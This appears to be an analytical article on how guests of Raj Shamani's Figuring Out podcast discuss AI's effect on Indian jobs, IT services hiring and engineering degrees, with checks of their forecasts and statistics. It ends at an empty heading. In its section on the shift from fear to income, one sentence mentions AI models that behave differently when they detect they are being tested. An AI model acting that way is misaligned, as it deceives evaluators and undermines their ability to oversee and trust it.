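# Raj Shamani's Figuring Out episodes on AI and the future of jobs in India

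## The podcast, its audience and its questions about AI and work

*Figuring Out with Raj Shamani* is an Indian interview podcast on business, politics, health and other subjects. Since 2022, several of its guests have discussed which Indian jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will take, whether an engineering degree is still worth getting, and what young people should learn. In November 2026, its channel became the most-subscribed podcast channel on YouTube.

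Shamani, 29, comes from Indore in central India. He began helping in his father's chemical-trading business at 16, sold his own dishwashing liquid door to door, and moved on to public speaking and online video. Sataua (2026), in *He started a podcast to meet billionaires*, dates the launch of *Figuring Out* to December 2020, after two earlier podcasts had failed, and describes a company that now employs nearly 200 people. Shamani told her that his motive was selfish at first, because he wanted to learn business from people who had succeeded at it.

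Shamani speaks Hindi mixed with English with most Indian guests, and English with foreign guests. His team releases the conversations in Hindi, English and Spanish, partly by automatic dubbing.

The show's stated purpose colours its guests' discussions. In the TuneIn directory listing *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out*, Shamani says that "The next 10 years is going to be The Golden Age for India". He promises endless once-in-a-lifetime opportunities but warns that viewers who fail to prepare and grow will miss their "Indian Dream". A newer description, which CreatorDB reproduces from the channel's YouTube profile, addresses "the 1.4 billion Indians who want to build, grow, and win". Both descriptions make individuals responsible for their own success. Neither leaves much room for the possibility, raised by AI, that someone prepares well and still finds no job.

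The podcast's subscriber record is an imprecise guide to how many people hear it. Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026), a press release, reported that the channel had 22 million subscribers on 13 November 2026, compared with 21.9 million for Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO* and 21.2 million for *The Joe Rogan Experience*. Bartlett had passed Rogan earlier that month, according to Podnews' *Bartlett’s crown snatched* (2026). Inquisitr's *Raj Shamani's Figuring Out passes Joe Rogan as YouTube's most-subscribed podcast* (2026) reported 23 million subscribers for Shamani by 30 November. It also noted that YouTube's annual ranking, which counts only watch time in the United States, has a political show, *The MeidasTouch Podcast*, first and Rogan second.

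Entrepreneur describes the audience as young entrepreneurs and professionals in India. It put the major 2025 episodes with startup owners and investors at 500,000 to a million YouTube views each. The channel had roughly 14 million subscribers at the end of that year, so a typical business episode drew at most one view for every fourteen subscribers. The press release also claims 1.4 billion views a month across all platforms. A dozen or so full episodes a month cannot account for that many views, so most must come from short clips, and a one-minute clip of a job forecast is unlikely to include the guest's caveats.

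### The job market behind the questions

The episodes use some Indian business terms without explaining them. *IT services* are the Indian firms that build, run and maintain software for clients, mostly abroad. They have long billed largely by the number of staff on a contract, which ties their revenue to their headcount. An AI tool that lets three engineers do the work of five is therefore a bigger problem for them than for a company that sells a finished product. *BPO*, or business process outsourcing, is call-centre, back-office and support work that a firm does for other companies.

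Indian engineers usually get their first job through *campus placement*, in which employers come to a college and hire its final-year students. The college a student attends therefore matters a great deal. The most sought-after are the Indian Institutes of Technology (*IITs*), and students get into them through the *JEE*, the national entrance exam for engineering colleges. ₹1 *lakh* is 100,000 rupees, and ₹1 *crore* is 10 million.

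### The episodes on AI and work

The show numbers its episodes with the letters FO. These are the main ones in which AI and work come together.

| Episode | Date | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| FO52 | September 2022 | Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder and group chief executive of Fractal, an AI and analytics company |
| FO100 | June 2023 | Rajiv Makhni, technology journalist |
| FO376 | 2025 | Vaibhav Sisinty, founder of the training company GrowthSchool |
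| FO432 | late 2025 | Vaibhav Sisinty |
| FO439 | late 2025 | Sowmay Jain, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Instadapp |
| FO469 | February 2026 | Varun Limaye, co-founder of Mesa School of Business |
| FO471 | February 2026 | Shekhar Natarajan, founder and chief executive of Orchestro AI |
| FO499 | spring 2026 | Vaibhav Sisinty |
| FO508 | May 2026 | Vishwa Mohan |
| FO583 | November 2026 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI |

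The less exact dates are estimates based on episode numbers, since the show releases about three episodes a week. Sisinty appeared in another episode in early 2026, which runs more than two hours and belongs with these.

Nearly everyone in the table founded or runs a company, and several of those companies sell AI or training. The table includes no labour economists and nobody who speaks for employees. The ten episodes are a small share of the podcast's nearly 600. Moon FM's chapter lists for other 2026 episodes cover property law, hair dye, cricket, the drug trade in Punjab and the war in Iran. AI is one of many subjects for Shamani, and he approaches it with habits he formed covering the others.

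### What Shamani asks

Those habits come partly from research. Sataua reports that before a recording, Shamani's team uses AI to study what the audience cares about, choose topics and prepare a brief of 30 to 40 pages with about 100 suggested questions. Shamani told her that his team competes for "the most valuable question", not the most famous guest. The questions are therefore decent evidence of what the company believes young Indians want to know. The best record of them is the chapter list published with each episode, although the headings may be in the team's words rather than Shamani's, and they don't show how the guests answered.

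Some of the podcast's questions are about which jobs will disappear. Figuring Out's listing for FO52 includes a chapter called "Is AI or technology eating all our jobs?" FO471 has "Will Service Businesses Lose Their Value?" near the end, and the early-2026 Sisinty episode has "Will Ai affect common people's lives?" and a companion chapter on small businesses.

A second group of episodes is about what to learn and how to get hired. FO52 opens with the mistakes students make during placements and later covers how to learn about AI. FO469 opens with whether building a startup can be taught, then covers the skills one at a time: unit economics (what a business earns and spends on each sale), talking to customers, and distribution.

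Several episodes also discuss how to make money. FO471 has "Where Can Youngsters Make Money Today?", FO52 closes on the "Next big industry", and the early-2026 Sisinty episode spends a long chapter on researching business ideas. Near the end of an interview, Shamani also has a stock question about what problem the guest would pay someone to solve. He asks it of Limaye, Natarajan and the founder of a hair-colour company. It's a clever question for this audience because each answer is a possible business, and the guest could be its first customer.

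Questions about what India should do are much rarer. FO471 includes the heading "Do You Think Digital Colonialism Will Take Place?", about a country's dependence on foreign technology. In FO473 Shamani asked the French president, Emmanuel Macron, what France offers young startup founders and what is sovereign about its AI, but those questions concern French policy. The clearest example is the heading "Unemployment: Who Is Responsible?" in FO474, an interview with the journalist Snigdha Poonam about scams and the young people who take jobs in them. FO52, FO469 and the early-2026 Sisinty episode have no comparable heading.

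The time stamps give a rough idea of where Shamani stays with a subject and where he moves on:

| Episode | Chapter | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| FO52 | Is AI or technology eating all our jobs? | 5 minutes |
| FO52 | How to learn about AI? | 7 minutes |
| FO52 | Risks the world can face from technology | 12½ minutes |
| FO469 | It's an exciting time to be a job seeker | 4 minutes |
| FO469 | Multinationals will create more jobs than startups | 7 minutes |
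| FO471 | Where can youngsters make money today? | 5 minutes |
| FO471 | Will service businesses lose their value? | 7½ minutes |
| Sisinty, early 2026 | Is AI the last human invention? | 20 minutes |
| Sisinty, early 2026 | Will AI affect common people's lives? | 4 minutes |
| Sisinty, early 2026 | AI models, and using them for research and business ideas (four chapters) | 80 minutes |

Nearly every episode treats the job question briefly. It takes up five of FO52's roughly 73 minutes. Figuring Out's own notes for the early-2026 Sisinty episode list job disruption and slower hiring at IT companies as topics, but the chapter on ordinary people's lives is shorter than the one on how to use the sponsor's product. Shamani spends more time on broad questions, such as whether AI is the last human invention, and on practical ones about which tool to use for which task. He spends only a few minutes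 on questions between these, such as whether a BPO worker's job in Indore will last three years or fifteen. FO471 is a partial exception, since the question about service businesses runs longer than the one about making money.

Minutes are a crude measure because a long chapter can consist of close questioning or a monologue, and jobs may come up under other headings. For instance, Video Highlight's *Steal this AI Prompt*, a machine-made summary of FO432, includes a passage on the job market, although the episode is mostly about tools.

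### From fear to income?

The focus of the episode titles appears to have shifted from losing jobs to AI towards making money with it. The title of FO52, released in September 2022, included the words "Loss of Jobs, Humanity in Next 7 years". By late 2025, FO432 was titled "Steal this AI Prompt: Business Ideas, Tools & Smart AI Hacks". FO469 followed in February 2026 with "How to Think, Build & Grow a Startup - Skills & AI Advantage", and another 2026 title included the words "Earn ₹1 Crore/Month With AI".

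This might have happened because FO52 came out about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A viewer in September 2022 could worry about AI but do very little with it, and Shamani would have had nothing to demonstrate in an episode on earning money with it. By 2026 the same viewer had several capable AI systems on a phone.

The emphasis on fear or income shifted mainly in the titles. The descriptions and episodes changed much less, and both themes appear at the start and end of the period. The FO52 description already included a promise of the next industry where people could make "insane amounts of money", alongside a question about how AI will replace all the jobs. The early-2026 Sisinty episode has practical chapters, but it still opens with twenty minutes on whether AI is the last thing humans will invent, and its description dwells on AI models that behave differently when they detect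 that they are being tested.

Earning money is also a regular topic on the show. Chapter lists for other 2026 episodes include how much a dermatologist can earn, the best niches for a cosmetics business and, in the episode on Punjab, how much a drug peddler makes. A title about earning a crore a month with AI may show only that AI had become an ordinary business subject.

All of this is based on a handful of titles meant to attract viewers. Shamani has a ten-person team that experiments on what makes people click, watch and subscribe. The title of FO583, "Sam Altman On Challenges Of Building OpenAI & Leading The AI Revolution", promotes the guest and doesn't fit the pattern in either direction. National coverage of that interview could be even lighter. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits* (2026) opened with Altman's security guards. The titles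 are reasonable evidence of what the team thought would draw an audience in a given month, but they don't reliably show what Shamani or his guests believed about jobs.

### How far he challenges his guests

Critics have long complained that guests can say what they like on *Figuring Out*. The best-known case is the June 2025 interview with Vijay Mallya, the former airline owner whom Indian authorities wanted over unpaid bank loans. It ran for more than four hours, was Mallya's first public interview in nine years and drew 20 million views in four days. The News Minute called it a "spin job" in a headline, and other commentators argued that Shamani did not challenge Mallya's version of events enough. In the same year, Shamani interviewed Umar Punjabi, a self-proclaimed currency trader, and deleted the episode after viewers alleged that Punjabi had been involved in scams. The actor Anupam Kher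 complained that the edit of his own interview had cut key remarks, and told Shamani to research his guests.

Shamani has responded to the criticism that he picks the wrong guests. In a 2026 interview with South Asian Trailblazers, *Raj Shamani*, he said that he puts "values over views" and turns down guests who offer large sums to appear. By November 2026 his team was also using AI to vet potential guests, according to Sataua. This doesn't settle whether he tests what his guests tell him.

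Shamani's team found that viewers were more likely to leave when he spoke more than his guest in the first seven minutes, so he now opens with a short question and lets the guest take over. This is sensible production, but it means a guest can lay out a whole view of the future before meeting any resistance. BuzzInContent's *Raj Shamani sets 18-month goal to become the world’s No. 1 podcaster* says prominent guests are drawn partly by the chance to reach a mass audience with less friction than in a newsroom. The episode notes include a standard disclaimer that the opinions are the guest's personal views.

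Corrections happen when someone has a reason to force them. In April 2025, Shamani agreed before the Delhi High Court to cut a guest's allegedly disparaging claims about Dettol, the antiseptic brand. No brand owner has a similar reason to challenge a forecast that AI will replace call-centre workers within five years. If the forecast is wrong, the people harmed will be viewers who chose a course or left a job because of it, and they are unlikely to go to court.

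## Which Indian jobs the guests expect AI to take

The written notes for FO52, FO469 and FO471 contain no job forecast that names an occupation, a date and a reason together. A forecast is most useful with all three, because viewers can then tell whether it applies to them and check it later.

The title of FO52, Srikanth Velamakanni's 2022 episode, puts "Loss of Jobs" within the "Next 7 years", which would mean by September 2029. Figuring Out's description and chapter list for the episode don't mention the seven years. The description says AI will replace "all the jobs", but Velamakanni may have argued against this in the episode. Unless the recording shows otherwise, the deadline and the word "all" should be attributed to the show, not to him. His opinion would be useful because Fractal sells AI and analytics to more than 100 of the Fortune 500, so he sees what large employers buy, though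 he also benefits if they believe AI can do a lot. The recording of FO100, from June 2023, is likewise the only safe source for what the technology journalist Rajiv Makhni predicted.

According to the notes for FO469, which TuneIn reproduces, AI "shifts the nature of work rather than eliminating opportunity", and builders who adapt early will stay relevant. This prediction has no date and is hard to disprove, because anyone who loses out can be told that they adapted too late. The claim in one chapter heading, that multinationals will create more jobs than startups, is easier to test. If that is Varun Limaye's view, it goes against his commercial interest, because his school trains startup founders.

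The notes for FO471, Shekhar Natarajan's episode, contain only questions about creative work and service businesses, such as whether AI will become creative enough to make things engaging. They include clearer forecasts for two American companies than for any Indian worker. One heading is "Nvidia May Face a Strong Downturn", and the description suggests that the AI search company Perplexity could struggle.

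### Altman on jobs

Sam Altman has often talked about jobs, but Hindustan Times' coverage of FO583 was about his personal life. The views below all come from outside the podcast.

In June 2023, Altman told an Economic Times event in India that AI systems were good at tasks and bad at whole jobs. His example was a computer programmer, who would come to manage something like a team of extremely junior developers (Mollman, 2023). This is much less reassuring for Indian engineering students than for working programmers, because the students were hoping to become junior developers themselves. Altman's description of AI's abilities is also out of date. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

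In 2025 Altman warned that some jobs could vanish, but he later told CNBC that the companies using AI most aggressively are often the ones expanding their workforce, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. That may well be true, but it's weak evidence about the effect of AI on jobs. Growing companies have more money to spend on new tools, so growth could be causing the adoption. And a company that uses AI to win customers can add staff while its rivals cut more jobs than it adds.

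Altman has also addressed India directly, in an Indian Express interview reported in NDTV's *'We'll Find New Things To Do'*. He predicts "a lot of jobs", arguing that every technological revolution has caused panic about work and then produced new kinds of it, but admits that the details are hard to predict. The article links India's particular anxiety about jobs to its 500 million people under 30. Altman's historical argument is about the long run, so it could be right even if a 22-year-old with a student loan struggles for a decade.

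Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026) reports that the two main dangers Altman named in September 2026 were moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate, with a "narrow middle path" between them. He did not name unemployment as a main danger.

### Why IT services is the hard case

Outside the podcast, forecasters who name an Indian industry tend to pick IT services and BPO, largely because those firms bill by headcount.

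An IT services firm usually staffs a contract as a pyramid. A few senior people deal with the client and design the system, while many recent graduates write routine code, test it and answer support requests. The firm profits from the difference between what it bills for each person and their salary.

Suppose a contract has 100 people on it, 60 of them juniors, and AI lets 40 juniors do the work of 60. The client has the same AI tools and can work this out, so when the contract comes up for renewal, the client asks to pay for 80 people. The firm can try to switch to a fixed price and keep the savings, which works until a competitor offers a lower price. Otherwise the firm has to find new work for the 20 people it no longer needs, or employ fewer.

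Firms that shrink their workforce rarely start with layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100,000 staff and replaces the 13,000 who leave each year with new graduates. To shrink by 5%, it can hire 8,000 graduates instead of 13,000. Nobody loses a job, but graduate hiring falls by nearly 40%. Small changes in a firm's size therefore cause large changes in the number of first jobs, and this would happen even if AI were equally good at junior and senior work.

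In *'Number Of Jobs Has Increased!'*, Jaideep Kewalramani of TeamLease EdTech, an employability company, said much the same as Warrier (2025): hiring had slowed in jobs where productivity had gone up, while new roles were appearing elsewhere. He also said there was no quantifiable data on AI's direct impact on Indian jobs.

One argument for keeping people is that AI agents still fail in odd ways. In Zerodha's *How Indian IT can flip the AI script, ft. Ameya P*, a speaker describes a company whose group of agents froze because three of them disagreed with the rest, even though the product had a rule for settling disagreements. Someone had to step in, and the speaker asks whether that person will still be there if the company has already let people go. I expect the person who can fix a frozen system to be an experienced engineer, so the anecdote supports keeping senior staff more than junior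 staff.

How much supervision AI agents need depends heavily on how reliable they are. NDTV reports a forecast that AI will be 90% to 100% reliable at technology tasks within two to three years, and the labour market would look very different at each end of that range. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job without an error only about 35% of the time, so a person has to check nearly everything. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and a few people can supervise many agents.

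### What the industry's figures show

The industry was still growing in the year to March 2025. Nasscom, its trade body, put revenue at about $283 billion, up roughly 5%, and employment at about 5.8 million, up roughly 2%. Revenue could have grown faster than employment because AI let firms earn more without hiring as many people, or because firms were putting to work the surplus staff they had hired during the pandemic.

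Graduate hiring looks worse. TeamLease estimated that IT firms hired about 230,000 new graduates in the year to March 2023 and 155,000 the year after, a fall of about a third. Weak demand and earlier over-hiring explain that drop better than AI does, because the AI tools of that period couldn't do most of a junior engineer's job. So much of the decline in first jobs came this early that AI probably doesn't explain all of it.

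Some of the work has also moved within India. A *global capability centre*, or GCC, is an office that a foreign company owns and staffs to do its own technology or business work instead of paying an IT services firm. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of them in 2024, with about 1.9 million employees. Everest Group's *Indian IT Faces Its Ultimate Reckoning* lists GCCs taking the best staff as one of three pressures on the industry, along with AI and tighter client budgets. So IT services firms can shrink without India having fewer technology jobs overall, though there may still be fewer jobs for beginners, since new graduates are seldom counted among the best staff.

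In October 2025 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published two scenarios in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*. Both start from the 7.5 to 8 million jobs in technology services and customer support in 2023, a wider group than Nasscom's. If India carries on as it is, the total could fall to about 6 million by 2031. With a large effort on training and AI development, the country could instead add up to 4 million jobs within five years. These are scenarios, not predictions, and NITI Aayog was recommending the policies that the optimistic one depends on. The pessimistic scenario, which is more informative, would mean losing a fifth to a quarter of the jobs. That would be terrible for the people concerned, but most of the industry's jobs would remain.

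### The TCS layoffs

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services firm, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Will Humans Make Money if AI Does it All?* called the cuts possibly the first big wave of an AI-driven shake-up, and reported expert warnings that nearly half a million outsourcing jobs could disappear within two to three years.

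There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the TCS cuts. TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed them to a skills mismatch, not AI, and the company said they would fall mainly on middle and senior staff, the opposite of what the pyramid argument predicts. The stockbroker Zerodha argued in its newsletter, *The Daily Brief*, that American clients were cutting back and that TCS had accumulated project managers without enough technical depth. It also said that medium-sized Indian IT firms competing for the same contracts were having some of the best times in their history. If AI were destroying demand for IT services, those firms should have suffered too.

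I find the comparison with smaller rivals most convincing. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because a client who expects AI to make software cheaper might delay a big contract with TCS and still give a small one to a specialist. But poor management and a weak American market are enough to explain most of what happened.

TCS's workforce shrank by more than twice the number of layoffs it announced. Its quarterly reports show a fall from about 613,000 employees in June 2025 to about 582,000 in December, a drop of some 31,000. The company must also have left many vacancies unfilled, which headlines about layoffs don't cover.

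Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable, because a chief executive may credit AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to keep staff calm. Kewalramani noted that Indian companies had not blamed AI for their layoffs. Altman, according to 3DTested, has complained of "AI washing", where firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Khosla's forecast and the industry's reply

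Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, made the most dramatic forecast about Indian IT, though on *People by WTF*, a podcast hosted by Zerodha co-founder Nikhil Kamath, rather than on *Figuring Out*. Robles, in *Billionaire Vinod Khosla Warns AI Could Reshape, Possibly Erase India’s BPO*, quotes him as saying that BPO will disappear as a business and that software services will "mostly disappear". He argued that nobody will pay for the traditional outsourcing model once automation is cheap enough.

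He added that "Disappear means transform pretty radically", and that companies' survival will depend on whether they can transform. This is a much weaker claim, because IT services firms have transformed radically before and employed more people afterwards. By February 2026 the forecast had a five-year deadline, according to Unity Communications' *Tech Investor Warns AI Could Disrupt India’s IT and BPO Model*.

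Ashok Soota, founder of the IT services firm Happiest Minds, has publicly disagreed with Khosla, also outside this podcast. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, gave Fortune (2026) a version of the industry's case. He does not expect productivity gains to affect headcount immediately, because clients will first have to spend heavily on simplifying and modernising their systems and sorting out their data. He cites the Millennium Bug as a precedent. Companies spent large sums on technology before 2000, and spending kept rising afterwards, though many people had expected it to fall.

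Joshi is probably right about the next couple of years. Large companies have a lot of old software, and AI is not much use to a bank that can't find its own data. But the 1999 precedent may not apply. More spending on technology meant more work for programmers then because only programmers could do it. If AI can do a good share of the modernising, clients could spend more every year while the number of engineers falls. Joshi's word "immediate" allows for this, so the two men disagree less about 2031 than the headlines imply.

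### Young workers in other countries

The best evidence that AI affects first jobs comes from the United States. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford first studied this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They sorted workers by age and by their occupation's *AI exposure*, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, not the share of jobs that will disappear. They compared groups within the same employer to avoid mistaking one company's bad year for an effect of AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

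In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap at 19%, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. Employment in the exposed group was 19% below that of their peers, which doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap can grow purely because companies hire fewer beginners. The researchers did not find that AI was pushing people out of work across the economy.

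3DTested reported that the Yale Budget Lab, using American household survey data, found no significant change in the mix of occupations or the average length of unemployment between ChatGPT's release and November 2025. The same article describes a survey in which 80% of executives said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms.

These findings are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the American workforce, so a serious problem for them could have little effect on the results of a survey of all workers. The Stanford result is more relevant to Indian students, but it can't be applied directly to India. Indian juniors do many of the same routine tasks, so the effect there may be similar or larger. But they also cost much less than Americans, which gives employers less reason to replace them.

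### Which forecasts can be scored

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FO52's title: loss of jobs | September 2029 | Too vague, with no number or occupation |
| FO469's notes: work shifts, and early adapters stay relevant | None | Impossible to score |
| Altman, 2023: AI is more likely to change jobs than take them | The short term | Right so far for American workers overall, doubtful for the youngest |
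| Joshi: no immediate effect on headcount | None, but he mentions a couple of years | Too early |
| Experts after the TCS cuts: nearly 500,000 outsourcing roles lost | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Open |
| Saurabh Mukherjea, investment manager: up to 18 million Indian jobs affected | 2030 | Too vague until someone defines "affected" |
| Khosla: BPO disappears | February 2031 | Open, and clear enough to score |
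| Khosla: IT services mostly disappear | February 2031 | Too vague, because "disappear" includes transforming |

Only Altman's 2023 forecast is old enough to score, and it isn't specifically about India.

Mukherjea's forecast is the largest and needs particular care. He made it on a podcast that NDTV does not name, drawing on projections linked to ServiceNow, which sells automation software. NDTV subtracts 3 million new technology jobs from the 18 million affected and gets a net loss of 15 million. That assumes every affected job disappears, but an accountant whose job is affected because they use AI to prepare a spreadsheet is still employed.

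The forecast of half a million job cuts deserves the most attention because it has the earliest deadline and would amount to nearly 9% of the industry's workforce. But it needs a clear definition of what counts toward the total. If outsourcing firms cut 500,000 roles in testing and support while GCCs hire 500,000 people to work with AI, the forecast would come true without any change in total employment.

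## Whether an engineering degree still leads to a job

Two of the 2026 episodes are about education, and the guest in each runs a school that competes with ordinary colleges. Varun Limaye (FO469, February) earned an MBA at Kellogg, worked as a senior product manager at Amazon in Seattle, and co-founded Mesa School of Business in Bengaluru. Vishwa Mohan (FO508, May) founded upGrad School of Technology. Limaye mainly blames a shortage of good jobs, while Mohan blames the entrance exam and the teaching.

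### Limaye's argument

Raj Shamani's *How to Think, Build & Grow a Startup* (FO469) opens with the line "The more you study, the more unemployed you are". The machine-made transcript, partly translated from Hindi, doesn't label the speakers, but the line is clearly Limaye's because it recurs about eight minutes in, during his explanation of the job market.

He estimates that India adds about a million white-collar jobs a year while 8 to 9 million people graduate, or about nine for every job. He reckons that fewer than 2% of those jobs pay more than ₹5 lakh a year, which leaves under 20,000. Three-quarters of these are repetitive back-end roles in which people never meet a customer and "can easily be replaced with AI". That leaves about 5,000 good jobs nationwide, so he concludes that young Indians can't rely on existing employers and need startups.

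Limaye's salary estimate is the weakest step. He says only that he could "probably bet on it", and it looks far too low. According to Video Highlight's *WHY Are Graduates UNEMPLOYED?!*, a machine-made summary of a careers video, the IITs, a small group of colleges, placed about 13,500 students in 2024. If most of those jobs paid more than ₹5 lakh, as IIT jobs usually do, the IITs would account for well over half of Limaye's national total.

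He doesn't think AI will reduce the number of jobs overall. He expects India to move from ten companies employing 1,000 people each to 1,000 companies employing ten each. He argues that large companies will lose because they protect their existing revenue, launch products slowly and bore talented people. In his customer support example, a powerful manager at a big company may block an AI voice product that would reduce the division's sales, while four people at a startup build it with AI coding tools.

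He believes startups will create more jobs than multinationals, a view that suits his business. The episode's chapter heading, "MNCs will create more jobs than startups", is the opposite of what he believes.

His model also doesn't solve the problem he starts with. Ten companies of 1,000 people employ as many people as 1,000 companies of ten, so there would still be nine graduates for every job. The jobs might be more interesting, and he makes a decent case that people learn more in small teams, but the total number of jobs would have to rise to help graduates who can't find work. Starting a company is also risky, since 82% of first-time founders fail, according to the episode.

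### Where the unemployment figures come from

Limaye says unemployment is 3% among people without a degree, 30% among people with one and 40% among 2024 IIT graduates. He calls the figures official but names no source.

The first two resemble figures in the *India Employment Report 2024*, by the Institute for Human Development and the International Labour Organization. The third resembles the IIT placement count, in which 13,500 of 21,500 registered students found jobs.

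| Limaye's figure | Closest published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% without a degree | 3.4% | Unemployment in 2022 among people aged 15 to 29 who can't read or write |
| 30% with a degree | 29.1% | Unemployment in 2022 among graduates aged 15 to 29 |
| 40% of 2024's IIT graduates | 37% | Registered IIT students without a campus job |

If these are his sources, he has mislabelled all three. Most Indians without a degree can read and write, and the same report put unemployment at 18.4% for young people with secondary schooling or more. Among all graduates aged 15 and over, the government's Periodic Labour Force Survey found unemployment of 13.4% in the year to June 2023, less than half the rate for young graduates. That is still bad, but many graduates who struggle to find work at 23 evidently find it later.

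None of this shows that studying causes unemployment. Surveys count people as unemployed only if they have no work and are looking for it or available to do it. A young man from a poor family who can't read will take whatever work he can get, perhaps a few days' labouring or unpaid work on the family's land, and the survey will count him as employed. A graduate whose parents can support her for a year can turn that work down and wait for an office job, so her unemployment is partly a result of having better options.

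Comparing graduates with people who left school early also makes education look worse at age 23 than it would at 35. A 23-year-old graduate may have been looking for work for six months, while someone of the same age who left school at 14 has had nine years to find it.

Limaye offers much of this explanation himself. He says that a degree leads people to expect higher pay, admits that there is "no clear data on this", and blames the poor quality of the available jobs. This is a sensible account of why graduates wait, but it doesn't support his opening line.

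### Forty graduates without a campus offer

The 40% figure for the IITs needs separate treatment, because placement offices and labour surveys count different things. Suppose 100 students register for campus placement and 60 get offers. A year later, the other 40 might look like this:

| What they are doing | Number | In the labour force? |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a job they found themselves | 15 | Yes |
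| Running a startup | 2 | Yes |
| Studying for another degree | 8 | No |
| Preparing full-time for government exams | 5 | No |
| Looking for work | 10 | Yes |

The labour force is the 60 with campus jobs plus 27 of the others, or 87 people. Ten of those 87 are unemployed, a rate of 11.5%. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be much higher. The rate would reach 40% only if every student without an offer were still looking for work and nobody had lost a campus job. Placement figures also leave out students who never registered because they already had other plans.

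The decline in IIT placements still matters because IIT students used to expect an offer before they graduated, and many had borrowed money or moved cities on that basis. According to the careers video, the placement rate had dropped from 93% to 86% at IIT Bombay and from 88% to 73% at IIT Delhi. In *The Great IIT Dream Is Cracking*, Deepanshu Mohan and Srisoniya Subramoniam (2026) found that roughly 30–40% of registered students at several top IITs had no job by the final weeks of the 2024–25 placement season.

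### Mohan on the JEE and recruiters

Mohan's best-known claim from FO508 is that the JEE is a long-running scam. According to Inshorts' *JEE is the longest running scam of India* (2026), he argued that the exam is extremely hard but doesn't build skills for the job market. As evidence, he said it had been years since Indian students reached the top 50 of the ICPC, the main university programming contest. This is weak evidence about jobs, because the contest involves only a few exceptional students from each country and most employers never ask about it.

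His complaint about teaching is stronger. According to Inshorts' *Indian engineering colleges are teaching outdated AI* (2026), he said that professors teach old machine-learning algorithms while nobody teaches transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but students elsewhere make similar complaints. One at a private college in Solapur says in Careers360's *‘BTech Not Enough’* that by the time a curriculum is updated, the technology is already outdated. Vision IAS's *Why India’s engineering education needs a reset in the AI era* (2026) also describes outdated curricula at many colleges, but says the IITs and a few others still have strong research. So Mohan's criticism probably applies least to the colleges that are hardest to get into through the JEE.

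In a clip from the show, a guest explains why those colleges matter to employers. He is almost certainly Mohan, because the clip carries the upGrad label and closely follows FO508's chapters, though Sozai's transcript, *How Big IT Companies Actually Hire People?*, doesn't name him. He says he graduated from an IIT in 2011, and Shamani introduces him as a former employee of Amazon, Oracle and LinkedIn.

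He describes a friend who hires for Netflix and rejects 97% of applicants immediately because their CVs don't fit the job. The transcript gives 3 to 4 million applications a week for one position, but he says the remaining 3% is 9,000 people, which implies 300,000 applications. The translation has probably turned 3 lakh into 3 million. Even 9,000 people are too many to interview, so recruiters favour colleges whose students have already passed a difficult exam. He says ten interviews at an IIT might produce two hires, while 10,000 elsewhere might produce none.

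Employers use the JEE to decide whom to interview, so the exam can get a student an interview even if it teaches nothing useful. That makes it much more useful to a student than the word "scam" suggests. It may be a waste for India as a whole if a million teenagers spend years on problems they will never see again, but a single teenager who opts out loses the advantage without changing how companies hire.

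He says the content of the degree hardly matters to IT services firms, which assume that new recruits know nothing and train them for about six months. When he was graduating, these firms interviewed only IIT students with middling grades, because those with top grades would soon leave. Amazon's interviews for junior engineers were mostly about coding and algorithms, which are standard in a computer science degree. A good degree therefore helps more in an interview at Amazon than at an IT services firm, although the services firms offer many more jobs.

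He presents AI as a way around the college filter. Companies now run many early interview rounds online with AI, so they can test applicants from colleges they would never visit. This could help a strong student at an obscure college a great deal. But applicants can also use AI to produce hundreds of plausible CVs, and overwhelmed recruiters may then rely even more on the college's name.

### What AI has added to an older shortage

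The 29.1% unemployment rate for young graduates is from 2022, and nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't have caused it. Limaye makes a similar point when Shamani calls this a frightening time for job seekers, replying that the situation was the same five and ten years ago.

India has long produced more graduates than good private-sector jobs. Free Press Journal's *The degree is certainly not dead only the job guarantee is* describes millions of young graduates preparing for competitive exams instead of working, because entry-level private jobs are insecure and badly paid. Some of them don't count as unemployed because they aren't looking for other work, so official rates may understate the shortage of good jobs.

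AI is a more plausible cause of what has happened since 2024, because it can now do much of a beginner's coding. But the 2024 placement season came during the post-pandemic hiring slump, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the slump. NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap treats gaps in computer science education as an existing weakness that makes the risk from AI worse. This fits the evidence better than the view that AI started the problem.

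Placement figures by subject would help show whether AI or a weak economy is reducing job offers. If AI is responsible, offers should fall faster in computer science than in civil engineering, whereas a weak economy should hurt both. The comparison would be imperfect because IT services firms have long hired civil and mechanical engineers to write code.

### The case for a degree

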